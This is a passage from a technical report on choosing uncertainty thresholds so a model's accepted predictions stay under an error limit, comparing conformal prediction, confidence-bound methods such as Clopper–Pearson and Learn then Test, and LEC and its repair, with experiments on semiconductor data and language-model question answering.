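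A similar correction applies to a model that predicts a single number. The method needs at least two dimensions, so Choi and colleagues duplicate the target y into (y, y). An error of 1 in both copies gives an error vector of length 1.41, so the limit L has to be multiplied by 1.41 too. If engineers rescale the targets before training, as they often do, they also have to rescale L.

The bound can also be very loose. Choi and colleagues prove a second result for targets with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each of D dimensions. If the noise is small compared with the length of the noise-free target, ℓ, their result implies that a well-trained network's score is roughly

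$$u \approx \frac{(D-1)\,\sigma^2}{2\ell}$$

With 25 dimensions, noise of 1 and a target length of 100, the score is about 0.12, but the typical error vector has a length of about 5. A user who compared the score with an error limit of 3 would accept practically all of these predictions, even though practically all of their errors exceed the limit.

The same result offers a way out, because it turns the score into an estimate of the noise:

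$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{u\,\hat R\,(1+\lVert \hat d\rVert)}{D-1}$$

In this example the estimate is about 1, which is correct, and multiplying it by √25 gives the typical error of 5. This product is a much better number to compare with L, but it only estimates the typical error, so it no longer proves that any particular prediction is unacceptable.

### The test on semiconductor data

Choi and colleagues tested their score on data from a chip factory. Their model takes 400 numbers describing how a wafer reflects polarised light and predicts 25 numbers describing the shape of etched holes. They trained it on 1,375 samples and tested it on 4,596.

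They compared it with an ensemble, evidential learning, and Monte Carlo dropout. Evidential learning trains one network to predict a distribution, including its own uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout repeats each prediction with randomly chosen parts of the network switched off and measures how much the predictions vary.

| Method | Pearson correlation with error | Spearman correlation with error | Errors within 1σ | Within 2σ | Within 3σ | Root-mean-square error |
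|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping | 0.84 | 0.76 | 68.0% | 86.7% | 91.6% | 5.40 |
| Ensemble | 0.32 | 0.12 | 68.2% | 87.6% | 93.8% | 4.68 |
| Evidential learning | −0.25 | −0.18 | 68.2% | 88.1% | 94.5% | 4.79 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | −0.08 | −0.06 | 67.9% | 89.6% | 95.7% | 6.56 |

The Spearman correlation depends only on the order of the cases, which is what matters for a threshold. The new score has a much higher correlation than the others, two of which rank the cases slightly worse than chance. However, the predictions that come with it have an error about 15% larger than the ensemble's. Choi and colleagues explain that small mistakes in the length and the direction can compound when the network multiplies the two. A user therefore starts with a less accurate model and has to withhold enough bad cases to make up for it.

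The σ columns show how well the scores measure the size of the errors. The researchers first multiplied each method's scores by a constant, chosen on validation data to bring the three shares as close as possible to the 68%, 95% and 99.7% of a normal distribution. Even so, 8.4% of the errors were more than three times the rescaled score, compared with an ideal of 0.3%. This was the worst result of the four methods. A lower bound does nothing to prevent this kind of failure, in which the score is low but the error is large.

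Choi and colleagues also plotted the unadjusted score against the error and found that the two were close, so they call the bound nearly tight on this data set. But they measure error as the root mean square over the dimensions, while the proof uses the length of the error vector. With 25 dimensions, the root mean square is normally a fifth of that length, so a score that matches it is well below the length it is supposed to bound. Comparing the score with an error limit may work well in this factory, but the observed match would justify doing so, not the theorem.

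The researchers didn't test the comparison itself. In neither the main experiments nor the appendices did they set an error limit and count how many predictions above and below it were unacceptable, and they didn't do this for the 95th or 99th percentile either. In the semiconductor experiment, they did use a filter that selects predictions with a confidence below 0.1. But they had first converted the confidences into ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the filter selects roughly the most uncertain tenth of cases, which makes it a quantile threshold at the 90th percentile of uncertainty. It selected samples with large errors that the other methods left among the confident ones, which is again evidence of good ranking.

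### Accepting a prediction when its interval is narrow

To justify accepting a prediction, the user needs an upper bound on its error, and a bound that always holds requires a strong assumption about the problem. *Selective Prediction from Agreement* (2026), for example, assumes a limit on how quickly a classifier's output can change between similar inputs. The method accepts a label only if every classifier that respects this limit and fits the known labels agrees on it. Accepted predictions are often very accurate, but the method's maximum coverage may be lower than that of an ordinary threshold.

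A more common choice is a prediction interval, a range around the prediction that contains the true value a stated share of the time, such as 95%. The literature uses "coverage" for both this share and the share of cases accepted, so this report calls the first the capture rate. An interval that does not contain the true value is a miss.

Conformal prediction can turn almost any estimate of spread into such an interval. Suppose that a model gives a prediction ŷ and a predicted standard deviation σ̂ for each case. For each of n validation cases, the user divides the actual error by the predicted standard deviation:

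$$s_i = \frac{|y_i - \hat y_i|}{\hat\sigma_i}$$

The user then sorts these ratios from smallest to largest and, for a miss rate of m, takes the ratio q at position (n + 1)(1 − m), rounded up. With 1,000 validation cases and a miss rate of 5%, q is the 951st smallest ratio. The interval for a new case is ŷ ± qσ̂. If validation and new cases are exchangeable, this interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time on average.

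The acceptance rule compares half the width of this interval with the error limit:

$$\text{accept if } q\,\hat\sigma \le L, \qquad \text{which is the same as} \qquad \hat\sigma \le \frac{L}{q}$$

If q is 2.1 and L is 1.5, the threshold on the predicted standard deviation is 0.71. This is a tolerance-based threshold, although it uses a 95th percentile. The percentile is taken over the ratios of error to predicted standard deviation, so, unlike a quantile threshold, it requires labels.

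The rule needs a spread estimate that varies from case to case. If a user takes the 951st smallest error without dividing by σ̂, every interval has the same width, so the rule accepts either every case or none.

When an interval contains the true value, the prediction is off by at most half the interval's width, which is at most L for accepted cases. An accepted prediction can therefore have an unacceptable error only if its interval fails to contain the true value. On average, this happens for at most 5% of all intervals, so accepted predictions with unacceptable errors make up at most 5% of all cases on average.

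### Why the guarantee weakens among accepted cases

That 5% is a share of all cases, including withheld ones, and the accepted-error rate can be higher. In the worst case, every miss happens in an accepted case:

$$\text{accepted-error rate} \;\le\; \frac{m}{\text{coverage}}$$

If the rule accepts 40% of cases, 95% intervals guarantee only that the long-run accepted-error rate is at most 12.5%.

Real results can come close to this limit, because an interval is sometimes narrow when the model has underestimated the spread. Suppose all errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, but the model predicts 0.7 for half of the cases and 1.3 for the other half. A 95% capture rate overall requires a q of about 2.37. The narrow intervals then miss about 9.7% of the time and the wide ones about 0.2%. If L is 1.7, the rule accepts the first half, and 8.9% of the accepted predictions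 have unacceptable errors. Withholding the other half doesn't lower this rate, because its errors are just as likely to exceed L.

If the predicted spread were always in proportion to the true spread, narrow and wide intervals would miss the true value equally often, and this problem would disappear. A user can check whether this holds by comparing how often narrow and wide intervals contain the true value in validation data.

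In *Selective Prediction Intervals*, Rubi and Katz (2026) measured the effect on 18 tabular data sets, using networks trained to give 95% intervals. When they kept roughly the 70% of cases with the narrowest intervals, the median capture rate was 88.7%, ranging from 70% on a wine data set to 97% on a video-processing data set. A randomly chosen miss had a wider interval than a randomly chosen hit only about 38% of the time, so withholding wide intervals tended to remove hits rather than misses.

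This shortfall is less serious for a user with an error limit. Among intervals that contained the true value, width was a fairly good guide to the size of the error. A miss isn't always an unacceptable error either, because a narrow interval can miss slightly while the error stays below L. Some of the shortfall may come from training the networks' intervals with extra weight on cases chosen by a different selection method, without later recalibration.

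Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, found the same problem with conformal intervals. They predicted how long patients would stay in intensive care, using 3,000 validation cases and 2,000 test cases. They accepted predictions whose intervals spanned at most five days, which is the half-width rule with an error limit of 2.5 days. The accepted intervals could miss the true stay more often than their stated rate. They also cite a more extreme case from drug discovery, in which the stated miss rate was 1% but more than 30% of the compounds selected as active were inactive.

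That case involved classification, where conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of an interval. A set that contains every label can never miss the true one. Solomon, Roquain and colleagues (2026) point out in *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* that all the misses therefore fall among the sets that exclude at least one label, which are the ones people act on.

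When few sets give a single answer, the error rate among those answers can be much higher than the rate across all sets. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) describes a model that predicts premature birth from electrical signals of the uterus. Its sets contained the true outcome nearly 90% of the time, but only 27.3% of them gave a single answer. The rest contained both outcomes and so could not miss. If about 10% of all sets missed, then 10 / 27.3, or about 37%, of the single answers were wrong.

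### Recalibrating on the accepted cases

The user can fix the intervals by calculating q only from the validation cases that the rule accepts, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. If the rule accepts 400 of 1,000 validation cases, a 95% interval uses the 381st smallest ratio among those 400.

This is straightforward when the selection doesn't depend on the validation labels. In the half-width rule, however, the cut-off L/q depends on those labels through q. A validation case helped to set the cut-off and a new case did not, so the two are no longer exchangeable after selection. For each new case, Jin and Ren find the validation cases that the rule would also have accepted if they had swapped places with it, and calculate the interval from only those cases. In the intensive-care test, this restored the stated capture rate.

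Widening the intervals creates a problem for a user with a fixed error limit. Suppose recalibration raises q from 2.1 to 2.6. A case with a predicted standard deviation of 0.7 had a half-width of 1.47, so the rule accepted it under a limit of 1.5. Its half-width is now 1.82. The new interval reflects the uncertainty more accurately, but it exceeds the limit and no longer supports accepting the case. If the user now withholds the case, the set of accepted cases changes, and so does the right value of q.

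*Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (Gazin, Heller and colleagues, 2024) addresses this circularity. Its method ensures that every reported interval is narrow enough and that the false coverage rate, the average share of reported intervals that miss, stays at or below a chosen level. One of the paper's examples limits intervals to a width of 2λ₀, which is the half-width rule with L equal to λ₀.

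The method works in rounds on a batch of new cases. Suppose there are 1,000 of them and the target is 5%:

1. The user builds 95% intervals for all 1,000 cases, and 400 are narrow enough.
2. The user multiplies the 5% by the share that remains, 400 out of 1,000, which gives 2%. With 98% intervals, which are wider, 320 of the 400 are still narrow enough.
3. The new miss rate is 5% × 320 / 1,000 = 1.6%, and 300 cases remain.
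4. The new miss rate is 1.5%. All 300 cases remain, so the process stops.

The final intervals miss in about 15 of the 1,000 cases on average. Even if all 15 were among the 300 accepted cases, the intervals would miss in 5% of those. An accepted prediction with an error above L must have an interval that missed, so on average at most 5% of accepted predictions have such errors. The actual proof is harder because the intervals all depend on the same validation data.

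The method accepts fewer cases than the simple rule, which would have accepted 400. It can also need more validation data than is available. If only ten of the 1,000 cases remained, it would need 99.95% intervals, which are finite only with at least 1,999 validation cases. With fewer, the intervals would be infinitely wide and the method would accept nothing.

Gazin and colleagues therefore offer a second version, which first uses part of the validation data to remove cases that are unlikely to get a narrow interval. A larger share of the remaining cases then passes, so the intervals need less widening. In some situations they are even narrower than the uncorrected ones. Solomon and colleagues note that it is unclear how best to tune this first step, and propose a method that jointly decides which cases to report and which set to give each one. In their classification experiments, it could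 report considerably more useful sets at the same false coverage rate.

Controlling the false coverage rate does little for a user who handles cases one at a time. With only one new case, the share of cases kept is either 100% or zero, so the first method makes no correction. The false coverage rate counts a withheld case as zero misses, and Jin and Ren show that an ordinary 95% interval already meets a 5% limit on it. Someone who inspects each wafer as it arrives needs a guarantee that holds given that the rule has accepted the case, such as Jin and Ren's.

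### Selective conformal risk control

For classification, *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2026) uses separate thresholds to decide which cases to accept and how large their label sets should be. The first threshold accepts a chosen share of cases, starting with the most confident. The second makes the label sets for accepted cases just large enough to meet a target rate α for misses, or for another loss between 0 and 1.

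The proof depends on treating the new case exactly like the validation cases. The accepted cases remain exchangeable if shuffling all the cases together would not change which ones the rule picks. A threshold calculated from the validation cases alone fails this condition because the new case was not used to set it. The first version of the method therefore ranks each new case together with the validation cases.

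With 999 validation cases and a chosen coverage of 70%, the method accepts the new case if it is among the 700 most confident of the 1,000. The other 699 are validation cases with known labels. For a target error rate of 10%, the method picks the smallest label sets that miss the true label in at most 69 of those 699 cases. This is one fewer than 10% of 700, which leaves room for a miss in the new case.

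The first version has to be repeated for every new case, while the second calculates both thresholds once and reuses them. The second version requires independent validation cases and adds a margin for sampling error. Its guarantee allows for a small probability, δ, that the validation data were unrepresentative enough to make the thresholds miss the target.

Xu and colleagues tested both versions on CIFAR-10 and on retinal photographs that doctors had graded for diabetic eye disease. Both versions kept the loss within its limit, with almost identical results. But the sets for accepted cases were often large. With the second version, they contained about 2.5 of the ten possible labels on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 of the five disease grades on the retinal photographs. A clinic that needs one grade for each patient could not use many of these answers directly.

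Xu and colleagues also describe a search for a first threshold that gives smaller sets, but their main guarantee doesn't cover its result. The guarantee also doesn't cover withheld cases, which they leave to a human reviewer or another model. They list numerical prediction as future work, so a user with an error limit in millimetres would have to turn to Jin and Ren or to Gazin and colleagues.

A user who doesn't need an interval for each case can instead choose a threshold that meets a target error rate on labelled validation cases. The score then doesn't need to be in the same units as the error limit or have a proven bound.

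## How is a threshold found that keeps accepted errors below a target rate?

The method so far is to choose the loosest threshold whose observed accepted-error rate on the validation data meets the target rate α, such as the one at 900 cases for a target of 2%. But the true accepted-error rate of a threshold chosen this way is often above the target.

A threshold can meet the target on a validation set by chance even if its true error rate is too high. Suppose the target is 2% and a threshold's true accepted-error rate is 2.5%. Among 900 accepted cases there will be 22 or 23 errors on average, but about one validation set in five will have 18 or fewer, which meets the target. Searching makes the problem worse, because a user who tries hundreds of thresholds and keeps the loosest one that passes is likely to pick one whose error rate on that set is below its true rate by chance.

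### An upper bound for one threshold

Take a single threshold, fixed before anyone looks at the validation labels, and suppose that it accepts n validation cases, of which k are errors. If the cases are independent and the true accepted-error rate is R, then k follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the rate at which k or fewer errors would have a probability of exactly δ:

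$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{Bin}(n, R_{\text{up}}) \le k\big] = \delta$$

If the true rate were higher than this bound, so few errors would be even less likely. The bound is therefore below the true rate for at most a fraction δ of validation sets. With δ = 5%, eight errors among 800 accepted cases give an upper bound of 1.8%, which is below the target of 2%. Sixteen errors among 900 give 2.7%, which is above the target.

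The same calculation works as a test. If the true error rate were exactly 2%, 800 accepted cases would contain eight errors or fewer 2.1% of the time. This is less than δ, so the threshold passes. At the same error rate, 900 accepted cases would contain 16 errors or fewer 37% of the time.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound:

$$R_{\text{up}} = \frac{k}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

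This bound works for any loss between 0 and 1, but it is very loose when errors are rare. For the 800 cases, it is 5.3%. Even with no errors, a user would need 3,745 accepted cases to certify a 2% error rate this way.

The binomial formula requires cases to be independent, not just exchangeable. Ten photographs of one patient's eye give less information about the error rate than photographs of ten patients' eyes, so counting them as ten cases makes the bound too low.

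### Several thresholds at once

Most users want to compare thresholds, and each added threshold raises the chance that at least one looks safer than it is. Suppose the user fixed the example's six thresholds in advance, from an earlier batch of scores. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by six, which raises the confidence of each bound from 95% to 99.17% and keeps the probability that any of them fails to at most 5%. The user can then take the loosest threshold whose bound meets the target.

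| Cases accepted | Errors | Observed rate | Upper bound, 95% | Upper bound, 99.17% (Bonferroni) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | 2 | 0.4% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| 800 | 8 | 1.0% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| 900 | 16 | 1.8% | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| 950 | 25 | 2.6% | 3.7% | 4.2% |
| 990 | 38 | 3.8% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| 1,000 | 44 | 4.4% | 5.6% | 6.2% |

With the correction, only the threshold at 500 cases passes, so the user withholds half of all cases even though the observed error rate at 800 cases is only half the target.

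Fixed-sequence testing is less conservative. The user orders the thresholds beforehand, normally from strictest to loosest, tests each one at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. In the example, the thresholds that accept 500 and 800 cases pass and the one that accepts 900 fails, so the user accepts 800 cases.

Testing the thresholds in sequence needs no correction for multiple tests. A user can end up with a threshold that breaks the target only if the first such threshold in the sequence passes its test. The true error rates determine which threshold that is, regardless of the validation data, and the probability that it wrongly passes is at most 5%.

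If the sequence began with only the 100 lowest-scoring cases, the user could never pass the first test. With a true error rate of 2%, 100 cases contain no errors about 13% of the time, so even finding no errors would not be strong enough evidence that the rate is below 2%.

*Learn then Test* (2021) generalizes such tests. The user lists candidate settings and computes, for each one, the probability of results at least this good if its true error rate were above the target. The user then corrects for the number of candidates with Bonferroni, fixed-sequence testing or another valid method. The procedure works even if the error rate rises and falls along the list. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the guarantee holds regardless of the original model's quality. With a poor model, fewer candidates pass.

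Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, had already proposed a method called selection with guaranteed risk. The user supplies a trained classifier, a confidence score, labelled data, a target rate and δ. The algorithm then runs a binary search over the cases ranked by confidence. At each step it computes the binomial bound at the middle of the remaining range, then moves to a looser threshold if the bound meets the target and to a stricter one if it does not. It returns the selected threshold and its bound.

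With 1,000 validation cases, the search takes ten checks, so the algorithm uses δ/10, or 0.5%, for each. In the example, the check near the 500th case passes because two or fewer errors would occur only 0.26% of the time at a true error rate of 2%. A check at the 800th case would fail because the corresponding probability there is 2.1%, which is above 0.5%. The search therefore ends between these two cases, at a point that depends on where the six errors between them lie. Each result determines where the next check falls, so the checks are not fixed in advance. Dividing δ by ten is still valid if the true accepted-error rate rises with the threshold, as it normally does with a good score.

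### Confidence bounds on language models

In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (July 2026), Dong and Shinnou applied both bounds to seven language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA and open questions from TriviaQA. The uncertainty score was semantic entropy, which is high when repeated answers to the same question differ in meaning. For each model, they split the data in half at random 100 times, each time choosing a threshold on one half and measuring errors on the other.

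With a 10% target, the Clopper–Pearson bound let Qwen2.5-3B answer 52% of the TriviaQA questions with an average error rate of 8.6%, compared with 38% and an error rate of 6.4% for Hoeffding's bound. With a 5% target, Hoeffding's bound yielded no threshold in any of the 100 splits for six of the seven models. The Clopper–Pearson bound yielded one in every split for four models, but in only one split for Vicuna-7B.

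Dong and Shinnou's theorem covers a fixed list of thresholds with a Bonferroni correction, but their experiments use a different algorithm. They describe it as fixed-sequence testing and therefore do not divide δ. But the published pseudocode tests every validation score in turn, continues after a failure, and returns the loosest threshold that passes. A threshold can therefore pass by luck after many others have failed, which stopping at the first failure would prevent. The average error rates were mostly below target, but the theorem does not guarantee this. Dong and Shinnou recommend a fixed list for anyone who needs the strict guarantee.

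### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control replaces the confidence bound with a much smaller margin. In its simplest use it limits missed errors as a share of all cases. If k of the n validation cases are missed errors at a given threshold, the rule takes the loosest threshold for which

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The extra error in the numerator stands for the new case, whose label is unknown. With 1,000 validation cases and a limit of 2%, the rule allows 19 missed errors, so the threshold lies a little beyond the 900th case.

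The proof has three steps:

1. Imagine that the user knew the new case's label too, and chose the loosest threshold at which missed errors make up at most 2% of all 1,001 cases. Because the cases are exchangeable, the new one is as likely as any other to be among the missed errors, so the probability of this is at most 2%.
2. The user does not know the label, and the rule assumes the worst. The actual threshold is therefore at least as strict as the imagined one.
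3. A stricter threshold never adds a missed error, so the probability is still at most 2%.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* points out that this probability is an average over both the validation data and the new case. The method also works for other losses, as long as they have an upper limit and a stricter threshold never increases them.

The accepted-error rate does not meet that condition, because a stricter threshold can raise the rate if the score ranks cases badly. The third step of the proof then no longer holds.

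Rewriting the error rate among accepted cases as a sum does not help, because the sum can still rise or fall as the threshold is loosened. If each accepted error counts as 1 − α and each accepted correct prediction as −α, the rate is at most α when the total is at most zero. With a 2% target, accepting one more case adds 0.98 to the total if the prediction is wrong and subtracts 0.02 if it is right.

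*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that the method can fail by almost any amount for losses like this. Its general remedy replaces each case's loss with the highest loss the case would have at the same threshold or any stricter one. Here, that remedy makes the method accept nothing. A correct prediction has a loss of zero while it is withheld, so its loss can no longer fall to −0.02 when it is accepted, and no negative losses remain to offset the errors or the margin.

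A less strict version applies the same operation to the average loss over all validation cases instead of to each case separately. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that this gives a lower curve, but the original rule then compares that curve directly with the target, without correcting for the finite number of cases.

### Linear expectation constraints

Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2026), in *LEC*, a method first released in December 2025, kept the sum and required a small surplus instead. LEC stands for Linear Expectation Constraints. The rule goes through all the validation scores and takes the loosest threshold at which

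$$\sum_{\text{accepted}} (\text{error} - \alpha) \le -1$$

where "error" is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. This amounts to adding one imaginary error to the count. At 900 cases the example gives 16 − 18 = −2, so the threshold passes. At 950 it gives 25 − 19 = 6, and the remaining thresholds are worse. Among the six thresholds LEC therefore picks 900, the same as the naive method.

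Wang, Aniri and colleagues tested the rule on eight language models and four models that also take images, with 500 random splits of the data. On TriviaQA with a 5% target, LEC accepted 72% of Qwen2.5-14B's correct answers, compared with 62% for the Clopper–Pearson bound. They attribute the difference to confidence bounds being overly conservative. They also extended LEC to systems that pass difficult questions to another model.

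But LEC is less cautious partly because its guarantee is weaker. Suppose 100 laboratories each draw their own validation set and choose their own threshold for a 2% target. With a valid 95% confidence-bound method, about 95 or more of them would have a true accepted-error rate of at most 2%, or no threshold at all. LEC guarantees only that if all 100 pooled their accepted cases, at most about 2% would be errors. Some laboratories could have a rate of 3% if the rates at others were low enough to compensate.

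| Method | Accepted in the example, 2% target | Intended promise |
|---|---:|---|
| Loosest threshold that meets the target | 900 | None |
| LEC | 900 | Target met on average over validation sets |
| Fixed-sequence testing | 800 | Target met with 95% probability |
| Bonferroni over six thresholds | 500 | Target met with 95% probability |

A guarantee on the average error rate across validation samples may be enough for a company that recalibrates hundreds of thresholds every week. It offers little reassurance to a hospital that sets one threshold from a single sample and keeps it for a year. Neither a guarantee on the average nor one on a single threshold fixes the number of errors in a particular batch. A threshold with a true error rate of exactly 2% will sometimes let through 25 errors in 900 cases.

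### A gap in the proof

The proof of LEC has a mistake in the step that extends the result to the new case. It assumes that the validation cases and the new case are still exchangeable after the user has chosen the threshold, but only the validation cases influenced that choice. Ordinary conformal risk control avoids this problem because its loss moves in only one direction as the threshold increases, which is not true of LEC's loss.

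In *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, Lin and Dong (August 2026) noted that the standard theorem does not apply to this loss and offered a weaker guarantee. Their method requires the average loss plus a small margin to be at or below zero at the chosen threshold and at every stricter one. The margin shrinks as the validation set grows. The guarantee is asymptotic, so it holds only in the limit of unlimited validation data, and it concerns the average over validation sets.

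They tested two language models on CoQA, a set of questions about passages of text, and MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. With a 15% target, they measured how often the error rate on test data exceeded it in 100 random splits:

| Method | Answers accepted | Splits above the target |
|---|---:|---:|
| Loosest threshold that meets the target | 56–67% | 61–72% |
| LEC | 46–65% | 18–27% |
| Lin and Dong's method | 43–62% | 7–14% |
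| Clopper–Pearson bound | 35–55% | 1–3% |

The order is plausible, but the results for the new method do not fit its published formulas. At a 15% target, the margin requires a total of about −0.85, and a single correct answer contributes only −0.15. Since the condition must also hold at the strictest threshold, which accepts just one answer, the method could accept answers only if at least six tied for the lowest uncertainty. Such ties are unlikely when scores are calculated from option probabilities, as on MedMCQA.

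A second discrepancy involves the variant of the method that drops the requirement about stricter thresholds. This variant is almost identical to LEC, but Lin and Dong report that it exceeded the target in 65% of splits on CoQA and 72% on MedMCQA, far more often than LEC did. Until someone explains these discrepancies, the figures are weak evidence for the method.

### The counterexample and its repair

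*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) showed that the gap in LEC's proof is real. In its invented population, uncertainty scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Predictions are always wrong when the score is between 0.10 and 0.20 or above 0.60, and always right otherwise. With a 20% target, thresholds up to 0.125 and from 0.50 to 0.625 are safe, but those in between are not.

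They applied LEC to validation sets of 25 cases from this population and calculated the exact result by summing over all 3,276 ways 25 cases can fall into the four score ranges. LEC finds no threshold in 54% of validation sets. Overall, it accepts 26% of new cases, and 20.8% of those are errors.

The excess of 0.8 percentage points is small, and Wang, Ye and colleagues chose this example after examining 33 combinations of population and sample size. It disproves the theorem but doesn't show that LEC is far off in practice. LEC's paper defines the threshold as the upper limit of all passing values, which is normally the next validation score. Implementing this formula literally would be worse, giving an accepted-error rate of 25.0% in the same population. LEC's published algorithm avoids this by considering only the observed scores that pass.

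On real questions, Wang, Ye and colleagues ran LEC in 60 settings, combining four language models, three data sets and five targets. The error rate over 100 splits exceeded the target in 21 settings, often by very little. In four of them, all on TriviaQA, the excess was larger than the variation between splits would explain. The worst was Qwen2.5-7B with a 5% target, where LEC accepted 2.6% of the answers and 7.3% of those were wrong.

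Their repair builds on *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026), which splits the proof of conformal risk control into two parts. The first shows that a loss that moves in only one direction makes the choice of threshold stable, meaning that adding or removing one case does little harm. The second shows that stability controls the risk. A method whose loss moves in both directions can therefore still have a guarantee if someone can show that the method is stable enough.

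The repaired method, SC-LEC, starts from a fairly strict threshold called the anchor. One set of labels certifies, with probability 1 − δ, that the anchor's error rate is comfortably below the target. A separate set of n validation cases then determines how far the threshold can move beyond it. If the anchor accepts a share p of all cases with an error rate R, it has a reserve of

$$\eta = p\,(\alpha - R)$$

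In the simpler of the paper's two versions, the threshold may move past at most h further validation cases, where

$$h \le \frac{(n+1)\,\eta\,(1-q)}{1-\alpha}$$

and q is an upper limit on the probability that the anchor itself fails on the validation set. The formula assumes the worst, that every newly accepted case is wrong, and stops when such errors could use up the reserve.

This is very cautious. In the 1,000-case example with a 2% target, if the anchor accepts half of all cases and the user knows its true error rate is 0.4%, the reserve is 0.5 × (2% − 0.4%) = 0.8%, and h is seven. The user can then accept about 507 cases instead of 500.

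The reserve was larger in the language-model experiments. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-32B with a 20% target error rate. It includes a version of Learn then Test that uses exact binomial tests, a Bonferroni correction over 20 thresholds and the same number of labels as SC-LEC. Each cell gives the share of answers accepted and, after the slash, the error rate among them.

| Data set | LEC | Anchor alone | SC-LEC | Learn then Test |
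|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CommonsenseQA | 99.96% / 16.0% | 67.3% / 5.4% | 77.5% / 7.8% | 99.9% / 16.0% |
| TriviaQA | 63.8% / 20.2% | 37.2% / 9.9% | 39.0% / 10.4% | 57.7% / 16.9% |

On CommonsenseQA the model is wrong 16% of the time, so a user with a 20% target needs no threshold. At that target, Learn then Test accepts nearly all answers, while SC-LEC withholds more than a fifth of them. Across the 60 settings, Learn then Test accepted more answers than SC-LEC in 51 and fewer in six.

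Learn then Test also gives a more useful guarantee for a single deployment, because it certifies the threshold actually in use. SC-LEC certifies only the average over the final validation sets, even after its anchor has passed. Wang, Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not show a practical advantage over Learn then Test. On this evidence, Learn then Test looks like the better choice for most users.

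### How many labels this takes

The smallest useful validation set is one in which the accepted cases contain no errors. With a true rate of α, the probability of no errors among n cases is (1 − α)ⁿ, and this has to be at most δ:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

For 95% confidence, this is roughly 3/α. The table gives the exact numbers and shows how quickly they grow with a few errors.

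| Target rate | Accepted cases needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The 299 cases are all accepted cases, so if the threshold accepts only a tenth of all cases, a user needs about 2,990 validation cases to get them. Cases that even the loosest candidate threshold would withhold don't need labels, because no test uses them.

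Testing more thresholds requires relatively few additional accepted cases. A Bonferroni correction for L thresholds replaces δ in the formula with δ/L. For a 1% target, the minimum rises from 299 accepted cases for one threshold to 477 for six and 597 for 20. Each doubling of the number of thresholds adds about 69 cases.

Confirming that a threshold meets the target takes the most validation cases when its true error rate is just below the target. If the true rate is 1% and the target 2%, about 600 accepted cases are enough in a typical validation set. If the true rate is 1.8%, as the example suggests for the threshold at 900, the user needs about 13,500. At 90% coverage, that means 15,000 validation cases, which would let the user accept 90% of cases instead of 80%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what a label costs and how many cases the system will handle.

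LEC needs fewer labels because its guarantee is weaker. A threshold can pass with 1/α accepted cases if none are errors, which means 50 cases for a 2% target and 1,000 for a 0.1% target. A single error among those 1,000 makes the threshold fail, although the smaller label requirement may still appeal to users who need a target as low as 0.1%.

### When no threshold qualifies

Sometimes no threshold passes the test. LEC then withholds all predictions, and Dong and Shinnou's algorithm reports that the target is unattainable. In practice, the cases go back to whoever handled them before the model was introduced. Using the strictest threshold anyway would give no assurance that errors stay below the target, because that threshold failed the test too.

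A threshold can fail the test and still be safe. With a target of 0.5%, none of the example's six thresholds passes, although the observed error rate among the 500 cases with the lowest uncertainty is 0.4%. More labels might show whether a threshold is safe. If the observed rate is above the target at every threshold, more labels will not help, and the user needs a better model, a better score or a higher target rate.

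Drawing new validation sets until a threshold passes raises the chance of accepting an unsafe one. An unsafe threshold with a 5% chance of passing each time has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. A user who expects to try again has to divide δ among the attempts in advance.

The 95% also applies to the procedure as a whole, including the times when it accepts nothing. Wang, Ye and colleagues illustrate this with a model that is wrong 40% of the time, a useless uncertainty score and a 20% target. Twenty labelled cases can certify this model only if it gets all 20 right, which has a chance of about one in 27,000. The procedure meets the guarantee because it almost always accepts nothing, but when it does accept predictions, 40% of them are wrong.

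Something similar may have happened in Dong and Shinnou's experiments. With a 5% target, the Clopper–Pearson bound gave a threshold for Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA in only 14 of the 100 splits, and the test error rate in those splits averaged 5.5%. For Vicuna-7B on TriviaQA, the only split with a threshold had an error rate of 5.7%. If the bound gives a threshold on one random split but not on most others, the user should check that threshold on new labels before relying on it.

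## What does a 95th or 99th percentile threshold control?

Users set a quantile threshold without labels, so it controls the share of cases they withhold but not the errors among the rest. A 95th percentile threshold suits a user whose reviewers can handle 50 of 1,000 cases a day. The share withheld will match the target only if new cases resemble the validation set, and then only roughly, because the threshold comes from a limited sample.

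### Which score to take

To accept a share q of future cases, the user sorts the n validation scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)\,q \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The n + 1 counts the new case. If it is exchangeable with the validation cases and there are no ties, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. It therefore scores at or below the threshold with probability k/(n + 1), which is at least q.

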